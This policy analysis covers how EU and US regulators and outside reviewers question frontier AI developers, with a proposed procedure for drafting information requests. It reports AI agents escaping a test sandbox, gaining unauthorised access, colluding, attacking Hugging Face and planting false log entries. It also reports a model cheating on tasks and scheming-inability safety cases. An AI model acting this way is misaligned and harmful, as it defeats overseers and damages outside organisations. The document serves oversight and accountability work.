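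Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the AI Office something more specific to ask about. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. During tests at Anthropic, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews as cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen confirmed in an interview that the Commission had demanded information from both companies and several Chinese firms, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

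It is unclear how many rounds of formal questions the two companies have received. Inside IT's report from 12 October could refer to the August requests, but later reports date the requests about the incidents to October. In November, a journalist at the news site Rapporteur wrote that the Commission had asked both companies for more information, which might mean the October requests or a further round.

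The questions described in November were more specific than the August topics. According to Uuk's summary of the article, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

A request for the number of incidents is harder to evade than a question about how a developer manages incidents. The developer has to decide what counts as an incident, search its records and commit to a figure. If another incident emerges later, the Commission can ask why the developer left it out.

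OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A full and honest answer could reveal a breach, so the possible investigations do not show that the answers were poor.

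### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised a legal question that could decide the outcome. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before its release, and some lawyers argue that this covers both incidents because they happened during testing.

The Commission could plausibly reply that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This reading explains why Article 55 mentions development, but it narrows the exclusion considerably.

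The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions either. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The agent's accidental escape fits that definition poorly because OpenAI had meant to keep the agent inside a closed environment, although an attack on another company's live systems does have real-world effects.

The answer may depend on which models were involved. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the OpenAI incident involved two models, including the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI could not easily argue that it was testing Sol before release. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reported that the Commission declined in September to say which versions were available in the EU. A model's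 release date also matters, because developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The exclusion seems more likely to protect a developer from a fine for the incidents than from questions about them. A developer that cannot contain a model during tests may also have weak security around the models it sells, so the Commission has good reason to ask. But if the courts accept the broad reading of the exclusion, the AI Office may have to wait until after release to ask about some of the most dangerous tests. The FAA, by contrast, asks most of its questions before an aircraft enters service.

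### What can American governments ask?

Cerrudo (2026) reports in *FTC Demands Answers From OpenAI and Anthropic About AI Safety* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations. A subpoena can compel a company to produce records, but it does not suspend the company's sales while the FTC waits for them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of the models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risk. New York's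 RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

Both laws rely mainly on standard reports, not on repeated questions about a particular model, and neither requires approval before release.

Three federal proposals would go further, although Congress had passed none of them by 4 December 2026. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

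| Law or proposal | Could the government keep asking questions? | Could it block release until satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| California's law | Only to a limited extent, since it relies on set reports | No |
| New York's law | Possibly, through the new office | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably, through evaluations | It could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, before approval | Yes, because release would require approval |
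| SAFE AI Act | Yes, through government evaluators inside companies | It could block a dangerous model |

The power to block a dangerous model is weaker than an approval requirement if the government must first show that the model is dangerous. The MONITOR Act is therefore the closest of the three to FDA drug review.

The SAFE AI Act could better help regulators work out what to ask, because evaluators inside a company might notice problems that never appear in its written reports. But it is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

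### What happens if the answer is never good enough?

Each regulator's default outcome determines who loses from an unresolved question:

| Product | Default outcome | Who must act to change it |
|---|---|---|
| New airliner | The FAA withholds the certificate | The manufacturer |
| New drug | The FDA refuses approval | The drug company |
| AI model on sale in the EU | The model stays on sale, though the developer may face a fine | The Commission |
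| AI model on sale in the United States | The model stays on sale | The government |

The Commission can order interim measures that keep a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings. It must have initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

A refusal to answer could breach the Act, but it would not show that the danger was urgent. The Commission would need other evidence of urgency, and the developer may hold most of it. The Commission might obtain some by demanding access to the model under Article 92.

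In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", Cornelißen reported. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers by switching it off. A recall achieves much less if the weights have been published, because the developer cannot retrieve downloaded copies.

The Commission has reasons to leave models on sale while it asks questions. Many people and businesses rely on them, and some unanswered questions concern minor omissions. Withdrawing a model because a developer missed one deadline would often be disproportionate. The delay in approving sugammadex also shows that keeping a useful product off the market has drawbacks. These arguments are weaker for a new model that nobody relies on yet.

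Fines may take a long time to influence developers. Christoph pointed to the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers. None of the early cases against large platforms led to a fine in the first year, and a frontier AI developer may release several models in that time. However, Christoph argued that the cases made companies take compliance more seriously.

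### Who reads the answers?

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan put the evaluations unit at 36 people in July. The two figures may come from different dates or ways of counting, but both are small for a team that has to understand several companies' leading models.

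Pour Demain, a policy organisation that also signed the open letter, recommended expanding the staff who supervise general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. The AI Office may need them sooner, because each broad request can produce hundreds of pages that someone must read closely to write a good follow-up question. It cannot quickly hire more specialists to check answers that developers can easily lengthen.

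The AI Office can get help from the EU's cybersecurity agency and from the Scientific Panel. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, and about whether people can still monitor new ones. Most of the panel's members work in academia, so they can bring expertise that the office lacks, but most also have jobs outside the panel.

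## What have outside reviewers learned by questioning AI safety cases?

Outside reviewers had been questioning AI developers' safety arguments for months before the AI Office sent its first formal requests. They had no legal powers, so they depended on published documents or the developer's cooperation. One team reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case with hardly any contact with the company. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, exchanged questions and answers with Anthropic for weeks, and later examined OpenAI's records of a serious incident. Reviewers with more contact learned more about the facts behind a claim, but the company had more control over what they could publish.

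### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, DeepMind researchers published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's general-purpose models. They argued that it could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. They did not try to prove that the model had good aims, which is much harder. Their argument was that it lacked the abilities that would make bad aims dangerous:

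1. To cause severe harm, a model with bad aims would need both stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get around human oversight unnoticed, and the model would need as much of it as the most skilled people have. Situational awareness is an understanding of what it is and where it is running, and a basic level would be enough.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of both abilities.
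3. It therefore could not cause severe harm, even if its aims were bad.

The argument can hold even if a reader is wrong about one ability, because the model is safe if it lacks either. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that it lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If the two are independent, there is only a 1% chance that it has both. But this relies on the argument's first step, that a dangerous model needs both abilities. A reader who is only 70% sure of that step can get no more than about 69% confidence from the whole argument. The two sets of results also may not be independent, since a model that deliberately did badly on tests could fail both.

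For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six people each spent about one day a week for three months reviewing the case, or about four person-months in total. They report that DeepMind clarified the meaning of its top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. DeepMind does not seem to have replied publicly.

The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and for publishing its tests, but found it had not defined "severe harm". DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers replied that until society agrees, a company has to specify the scale of harm its case covers. They used their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

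The setting was also unclear. DeepMind said its case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by its own researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Search and Google Cloud. A harmful change to one of those products could affect billions of people. DeepMind did not specify which tools the model could use or who would supervise it.

The case also lacked a proper expiry condition. DeepMind expected it to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months, but named no measurable change that would end its validity sooner. The company had commercial reasons to develop some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe. For example, a model that understands its situation is more useful as an assistant.

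The reviewers judged DeepMind's safety case by the standard for deploying a model, although the company may have meant it only as research. Some of their complaints, such as the one about the lack of formal hazard records, would be unfair to a research paper, but the missing definition matters either way.

### A premise supported by an analogy

DeepMind justified requiring such exceptional stealth by comparing models with human employees. It claimed that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do so. DeepMind said it supported this claim with "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company.

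They looked for counterexamples and highlighted two:

- **CrowdStrike, July 2024.** The security company sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone.
- **Knight Capital, August 2012.** The trading firm installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. It lost over $460 million.

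Nobody needed stealth in either case. Someone with access to an important system made a change, and the usual controls did not catch it.

The CrowdStrike outage contradicts DeepMind's claim as worded, if losses above $1 billion count as severe. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold, so it shows only that similar failures happen on a smaller scale.

Both events were accidents, while DeepMind was concerned with deliberate sabotage. DeepMind could reply that nobody at CrowdStrike was trying to get a harmful change past a reviewer. That reply is weak, because a model with bad aims could make its change look like an honest mistake, and it would not need to stay hidden once the damage was done. DeepMind could also reply that Google checks its updates more carefully. That could be a good answer, but DeepMind would have to describe the checks. The examples show that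 the premise needs better support, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have carried out such an attack.

The reviewers also thought the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the tested abilities in use. They described a working AI system as having eleven components, including memory, access to tools, safety monitors and human supervisors. DeepMind had tested only one of these, the language model. Stored notes from earlier tasks, for example, might give a model awareness of its situation that it would not show in a short test.

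The reviewers had to build that system model, along with a list of ways the AI could cause harm and a definition of severe harm, because DeepMind had not published its own. They noted that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and requested the missing documents before spending more time on it. The FDA does much the same when it refuses to file an incomplete drug application. Most of the problems were apparent when the reviewers first read the case, so an early rejection might have saved much of the four person-months.

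### METR's questions to Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which are similar to safety cases. In October 2025, after seeing unredacted drafts, METR published its first review of one, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In February 2026, it began reviewing a report on Claude Opus 4.6. In that report, Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage, for example by planting weaknesses in software or corrupting the training of later models.

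The exchange took about three weeks. Anthropic shared its unredacted report on 11 February, and METR's staff could question Anthropic employees in a shared chat channel and in comments on the document. METR asked for more information on over two dozen points, some of which took several messages to settle. It sent a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March.

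METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) records how some of the answers affected its opinion:

| Subject | What Anthropic told METR | Effect on METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Whether training tasks rewarded the model for seeking power | Its automated scan had failed on 4% of tasks, but staff had done a basic check of those | Reduced the issue from significant to minor |
| Whether the model reasons openly about cheating when it cheats | It generally did in the test concerned | Dropped the issue |
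| A missing score on a test of rare, deliberate failures | The score was low | Dropped the issue |
| A high score for secretly completing side tasks | The experiment had faults, and the true score was probably lower | Worried slightly less about this ability, but slightly more about faults in other experiments |

The last answer was reassuring about the model but less so about Anthropic's testing. A reviewer would not have learned either of these things from the published report alone.

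After reading the revised report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. The first significant issue was that Anthropic had not clearly explained which abilities a model would need for sabotage. The second was that Anthropic's argument relied too heavily on one stage of training as the source of bad aims.

These changes made the report more precise and better argued, but METR's record does not show that they made the model safer. The issues METR removed from its review concerned reasoning, scope and missing detail, and three weeks left little time for major new experiments. METR had also recommended changing the safeguards themselves by monitoring close to 100% of Anthropic's Claude Code sessions instead of 10%, and that recommendation was still in the updated review.

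METR could also judge whether Anthropic was redacting text to hide weaknesses. It read all five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and found the redactions largely reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have released part of one. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions. Regulators could have a trusted reader review commercially sensitive evidence in the same way when a developer objects to publishing it.

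### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

In a second review, METR examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automating research and development. Anthropic based its view of the model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

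Five of the 16 had initially answered differently. Three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card and explained that the five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

When METR looked into these follow-ups, Anthropic told it that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) suggested the more accurate summary that fifteen employees had put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

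The design of the survey mattered more than the missing answer, and METR could assess it because Anthropic had shared the questions. The most reassuring option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have had to give the same answer as one who thought it was zero, so even sixteen such answers could not show that the risk was very low. Employees were also told in the survey that it would help decide whether to rule out a higher risk level, and were asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

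Anthropic had followed up only with the five employees who gave worrying answers. This can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure, because if some of the other eleven had also misunderstood the question, they had no similar opportunity to change their answers. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Anyone who questions people repeatedly, including a regulator, should follow up on some of the reassuring answers too.

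### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusions in both reviews, but it judged the evidence in the section on automated research inadequate. With only that evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It was persuaded by its own tests and by the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

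In the sabotage review, METR had similarly drawn confidence from several weeks of public use without a major incident. That was reasonable because the model was already on sale, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a release would not have had that evidence. By METR's account, the research section would not have been enough by itself.

The main dispute about sabotage remained unresolved. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6 in simulated situations and found no evidence of consistent, dangerous aims. In its review of the revised report, METR (2026) still objected that the model might recognise such situations as tests and behave better in them. METR also had its own evidence that Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks. It considered this far less serious than a consistent hidden aim, but thought it made other undetected problems more plausible.

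METR also wanted Anthropic to restore a caveat from its 2025 report, which said that the argument about sabotage at other AI companies would be much weaker if one of them started using Claude on a large scale with poorer safeguards. The revised report did not include this caveat. Anthropic could have dealt with this by adding a sentence, whereas more correspondence could not have settled the dispute about tests, which needed new experiments.

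### What OpenAI's records revealed

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the critic of safety cases mentioned earlier, to study the agents' behaviour. The three reviewers had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

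METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used these records to show that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. People had believed that only one or two agents were involved in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR also found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test, rather than stealing the answers.

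The investigators had planned to spend only two days at OpenAI. After their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data, the company invited them back for two more days. When their second report noted that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a broader set of transcripts. The investigation improved because they told OpenAI exactly what was missing and it supplied more.

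It is hard to say how much OpenAI would have discovered alone, because it was still investigating and published its findings on the same day as METR. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed its analysis. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

Agents had planted false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The ones investigators found were small and easy to notice, but a regulator cannot assume that an AI system's logs are accurate if the system could have altered them. The three investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they had to use AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigators could not question the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

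The investigation also left out much of what a safety case would have to address. OpenAI limited it to events up to 13 July, which excluded a later break-in to the company's own systems. Greenblatt (2026), a summary with the same title, says the agreement also excluded the question of how effective OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were. The report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but not of whether OpenAI could prevent a repeat.

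### What can outsiders see of OpenAI's safety cases?

OpenAI was still working on a framework for safety cases when it published its guidelines in September. By 18 November, it had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to employee use and another before public release.

Outsiders can read the guidelines and OpenAI's general description of its safeguards, but the company does not appear to have published a completed safety case. They therefore cannot check whether the claims in a case are precise or the evidence is relevant. They also cannot tell how often the internal reviewers who write dissenting reports have changed a decision.

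DeepMind published its safety argument, and outside reviewers found faults in it. Anthropic publishes its risk reports with redactions, but lets its technical employees and some outsiders read the redacted text. OpenAI's safety cases have attracted less detailed criticism only because OpenAI has published less for reviewers to criticise. DeepMind's reviewers worried that their criticism might discourage other companies from publishing. A regulator that required a safety case from every developer would stop companies from avoiding criticism through secrecy.

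OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The programme could address some of the gaps in the August investigation, but it was less than three weeks old in early December.

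### How independent were the reviewers?

The companies had some control over each review:

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic, sabotage report | OpenAI, July incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Clarification of the top claim | Unredacted report and answers to over two dozen questions | Transcripts, messages and interviews with staff |
| Scope | Reviewers chose what to examine | The claims in Anthropic's report | OpenAI set the dates, and METR answered seven agreed questions |
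| Company's power over publication | Could comment on a draft | Could redact the review or veto it | Could redact non-public information |

METR accepted no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. Its dependence on the companies' goodwill is a greater concern. METR acknowledged that it had considered whether its report might deter developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but a regulator with a legal right to the records would not need to weigh the same risk.

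Anthropic's veto seems to have had little effect in practice. METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and made no other redactions. Anthropic had also let METR announce that a review was under way, so if it had then blocked publication, outsiders would have noticed and could have assumed that the review was unfavourable. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

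A developer can also skip external review. The blogger thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, had the authority to request an external review of Anthropic's August 2026 report but had not requested one.

### Can employees answer freely?

METR's reviews depended on employees willing to explain things the company had not written down. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

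The three disputed this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintained that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

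Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling a reviewer something important about safety. OpenAI also has legitimate secrets, including details that would help people misuse its models.

The dismissals could make other employees more cautious even if OpenAI's account is correct. A researcher who is unsure what the rules allow has good reason to give an outside reviewer a short, safe answer or refer the question to a lawyer. The reviewer would then get more boilerplate and might not know why. The same fear could affect replies to a regulator, as it may have with the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

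OpenAI's new protocols for embedded assessors cover discussions with employees. They will be most useful if employees know in advance what they may disclose and can answer unexpected questions without first asking a manager whose work the assessor is examining.

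## How should an AI information request be written to prevent empty answers?

A regulator can control how it words its questions, even though it can't make a developer's employees feel free to talk. Even an honest company may give an empty answer to a loosely worded question.

In September 2026, US Senator Richard Blumenthal sent OpenAI's chief executive questions about the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. He asked for all incidents in which agents had "escaped containment and engaged in unauthorized activities", according to *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, from his office. Asking for a complete list was sensible because OpenAI would have to search its records and commit to an answer. But the word "and" would let the company leave out an agent that escaped and did nothing further.

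In another passage, Blumenthal asked at least four questions in two sentences: whether OpenAI had restricted what outside investigators could see, why it had given them data from only a limited period, whether it had refused any of their requests, and whether it had supplied data about a German website that agents had reportedly used to communicate. OpenAI could answer three in detail and the fourth vaguely, and a busy reader might not notice. Blumenthal set a deadline of 24 September but named no penalty for missing it.

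### A drafting procedure

The nine steps in this table would close most gaps of that kind. "Precedent" means that some regulator already uses the step, not that anyone has proved it effective. Nobody appears to have used all nine together on an AI developer.

| Step | Precedent or inference? |
|---|---|
| Put one claim in each question | Precedent: the FAA writes a separate issue paper on each significant question |
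| Give the reason for asking, without hinting at the answer you want | Precedent: the NRC's guidance for its reviewers |
| Ask for existing records instead of descriptions | Precedent: FDA inspectors compare trial data with clinics' original records |
| Write down what an adequate answer must contain before reading the reply | Partial precedent: NRC reviewers draft their evaluation first and leave holes for what they lack |
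| Require a list of relevant tests not run and results not used | Mostly inference |
| Have a named senior person sign the answer | Inference, and proposals for AI conflict on it |
| Keep a shared list of open items | Precedent: the EMA sends companies a list of outstanding issues |
| Close each question in writing, with reasons and an expiry condition | Precedent in aviation for written closure; the expiry condition is inference |
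| State at the start what will happen if no adequate answer arrives | Precedent where a product needs approval; inference for AI models already on sale |

An evasive answer is easier to spot when each question contains only one claim, because the reply has only one thing to address. It also helps if the regulator explains why it is asking. If it says it is worried about managers stalling in a real shutdown, a reply about how smoothly a drill went clearly does not address that worry.

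A regulator that cannot keep a model off the market can still set a consequence for failing to answer. It could treat the claim in question as unsupported in every later decision about the developer, test the model itself, publish that the question is still open, or start proceedings for a fine. The request should state the consequence, because it can't affect how much effort the developer puts into the answer if the developer only learns of it afterward.

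Splitting questions gives the developer more to answer, and other people are sending questions too. The staff who can answer them are often the ones who should be fixing the problem. IAPP reported that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the same attack, due on 1 October, a week after Blumenthal's deadline. The two senators wrote separately, even though they had sponsored an AI bill together.

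A cap on rounds would limit the burden but, like the NRC's restriction on second rounds, it could block the follow-ups that reviewers most need. A cap on open questions might work better. A regulator allowed only ten open questions per developer at a time would have to choose the ten that mattered most. A developer might then stall on all ten to keep others from being asked. To prevent this, the regulator could close a question after three failed rounds, mark the claim "unsupported" and apply the consequence it had announced. This idea has no precedent, and the limit of ten is arbitrary.

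The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argued that channels for reporting AI risks should be "precisely scoped and tailored to specific impacts and outcomes". Precise questions get better answers, but a regulator that asks only precise questions will not hear about hazards it has not thought of. Each review should therefore include at least one broad question, such as "Which risk of this model most worries your own safety staff, and where have they written it down?"

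### Could a developer with an unsafe system say the same?

Before sending a question, the regulator can give it to a colleague who did not write it. The colleague imagines a developer whose system is unsafe and drafts the most reassuring reply this developer could truthfully give. If that reply would satisfy the colleague, the question needs rewriting. This is a rough way to judge the likelihood ratio without estimating probabilities.

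*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this sentence from Google DeepMind's framework: "Where appropriate, we may engage relevant and appropriate external actors, including governments". A company that had never spoken to a government could truthfully write the same. The question "Do you consult governments about acceptable risk?" invites this kind of answer. A regulator could instead ask the company to name each government body it consulted about a particular model, and to give the date and the advice it received.

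The same test is useful for questions that researchers have proposed. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, listed what developers should reveal about models they use for their own research and engineering. They noted that neither California's law nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies this. Three of their questions, shortened, show how much the wording matters:

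| Proposed question | What a developer with weak safeguards could truthfully reply | A harder question to answer emptily |
|---|---|---|
| What safety measures are in place? | "Output monitoring, logging and human review" | What share of agent sessions did your monitors cover last month, and how many of their alerts did a person read within an hour? |
| How have you stress-tested your safeguards? | "We tested whether models could fool our monitors" | Please send the report of every such test this year, including any in which the model succeeded |
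| What proportion of changes to your training pipeline does a human expert review? | A low figure, which would stand out | The original is already good; add a request for the review records of 20 changes that the regulator picks |

The comparison is a little unfair, because Charnock and his co-authors meant their list partly for public documents, where a summary may be all a company can safely give.

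A weakness of the screening test is that the colleague has to know enough about AI systems to imagine how one could be unsafe. A language model could help by drafting twenty possible replies in a few minutes. The regulator should run it on its own computers to avoid showing draft questions to a model that belongs to the company about to receive them.

Developers can use the same tools to produce a fluent, well-organised reply with almost no effort. This is the best reason to prefer records that existed before the question was asked. When METR reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report in 2025, it received three kinds of private evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The existing documents are the hardest to tailor to a reviewer's concerns.

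Records may be unreliable if an AI system could have changed them. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record such behaviour as carefully as their most critical security systems. A regulator requesting logs should therefore also ask who or what could have edited them.

### An illustration in three rounds

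The exchange in this part is invented. It concerns the claim that a model's test environment has no route to outside systems.

After the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, a regulator would have good reason to ask whether a developer's test environments are cut off from the internet. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic had mistakenly left its test machines connected. One of Meta's models also got online from a misconfigured environment and compromised another company.

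The regulator starts with a broad question: "How do you make sure that models cannot reach outside systems during testing?" The developer replies, "We test models in secure, isolated environments with several layers of protection, which we review regularly in line with industry best practice."

This is a boilerplate answer. A developer whose machines were online by mistake could have written it in good faith, so the screening test must allow for honest error as well as concealment. The answer's one use is that it commits the developer to the word "isolated".

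Before writing again, the reviewer records what an adequate answer would contain in a dated note, which she files. She wants a test result for every environment the model ran in. Each test must have been run after the last change to that environment, by people who did not build the environment.

Her second question is more specific: "You told us you test models in isolated environments. We are asking because other developers did not know their environments were connected to the internet. Please list every environment in which this model ran between 1 June and 31 August. For each one, give the date and result of the latest attempt to reach an outside system from inside it."

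The developer answers, "In May, an independent security firm spent two weeks trying to reach outside systems from our standard test environment and failed. We attach its certificate."

This answer may be entirely true, and it is much better evidence than the first reply. A reviewer who had not written down what she needed might well accept it. But the answer covers one environment, and the word "standard" suggests there are others. The test also took place before the period in question, so the developer may have changed the environment since. Finally, the certificate does not show whether the testers got out before someone repaired a fault.

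The third question covers what the developer's reply left out: "Your reply covers one environment, which you tested in May. Please send the system's own record of every environment in which the model ran from June to August, the record of changes to each, and the full report of each test, including any attempt that succeeded. If nobody has tested an environment since its last change, write 'not tested'."

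The developer sends a list of 14 environments. It has test reports for 11 and marks the other three "not tested", explaining that two teams had set them up for short projects.

The regulator now has an admitted gap and a record it can check. It can pick some of the 11 environments at random and compare their entries with the original files. If three entries were false, checking three would have a 66% chance of exposing at least one, and checking six would have a 94% chance. The extra checks may be worthwhile for an environment in which the developer tests hacking.

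The regulator closes the question for the 11 environments and records its reasons. It keeps the other three on the list of open items, and the developer must stop using them for this model until someone has tested them. A regulator without the power to order this could refuse to rely on test scores from those three, because a model with internet access might have looked up the answers.

The closure note should state that testers with specified skills searched the 11 environments for a specified time and found no route out, not that no route exists. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that safety engineers often have to show that a dangerous failure has a probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can do this by testing a system only from outside. The developer therefore also needs evidence that it would notice an escape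 quickly and could stop it.

### Who decides what is good enough?

The reviewer in the illustration had to write her own standard because AI regulators have no agreed one for most such questions. The EU is still deciding how to judge outside evaluators. In July 2026 the AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Its report on the meeting, published with the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* in October, gives only its current views, which may change.

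*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting template for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It sets out what a developer should report and includes a form to fill in. The form makes omissions obvious and lets readers compare companies. But a developer can complete every box truthfully and still have run a test too weak to reveal a dangerous capability, so someone must still judge the evidence.

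A regulator can set a standard for one developer without waiting for a general one. The FAA, for example, specified a flame test for one manufacturer's titanium engine mounts, and it can turn requirements it keeps repeating into public guidance. In the meantime, though, two AI developers might face different standards depending on who reviewed them. If the regulator published each standard once the question was closed, with confidential details removed, other developers and outside experts could object.

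Deciding how much to tell the developer beforehand is harder. Applicants can reasonably expect to know what they must show, but developers may learn to meet the requirements on paper without making anything safer. The risk depends on what compliance requires. A manufacturer that knows about the flame test can pass only by building mounts that survive it, whereas a developer that knows the regulator wants a "documented escalation policy" can quickly have an AI system write one. The regulator can therefore announce any standard that requires a change to the system itself. It should withhold details that would help a developer prepare only its paperwork, such as which dates and environments the regulator will check.

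The standard should also cover evidence that the developer would rather not mention. *Lessons from External Review* recommends that developers disclose which precautions they did not take against a model deliberately doing badly on a test, and what evidence would overturn their conclusion. A regulator could go further and require a list of relevant tests that the developer considered but did not run, with reasons, and a list of relevant results that it left out of the safety case. Both lists would have to be limited to the claim in question, since a large developer runs far more tests than a regulator could review. A developer could still omit something, but a regulator can punish an incomplete answer to a direct question more easily than a failure to volunteer information.

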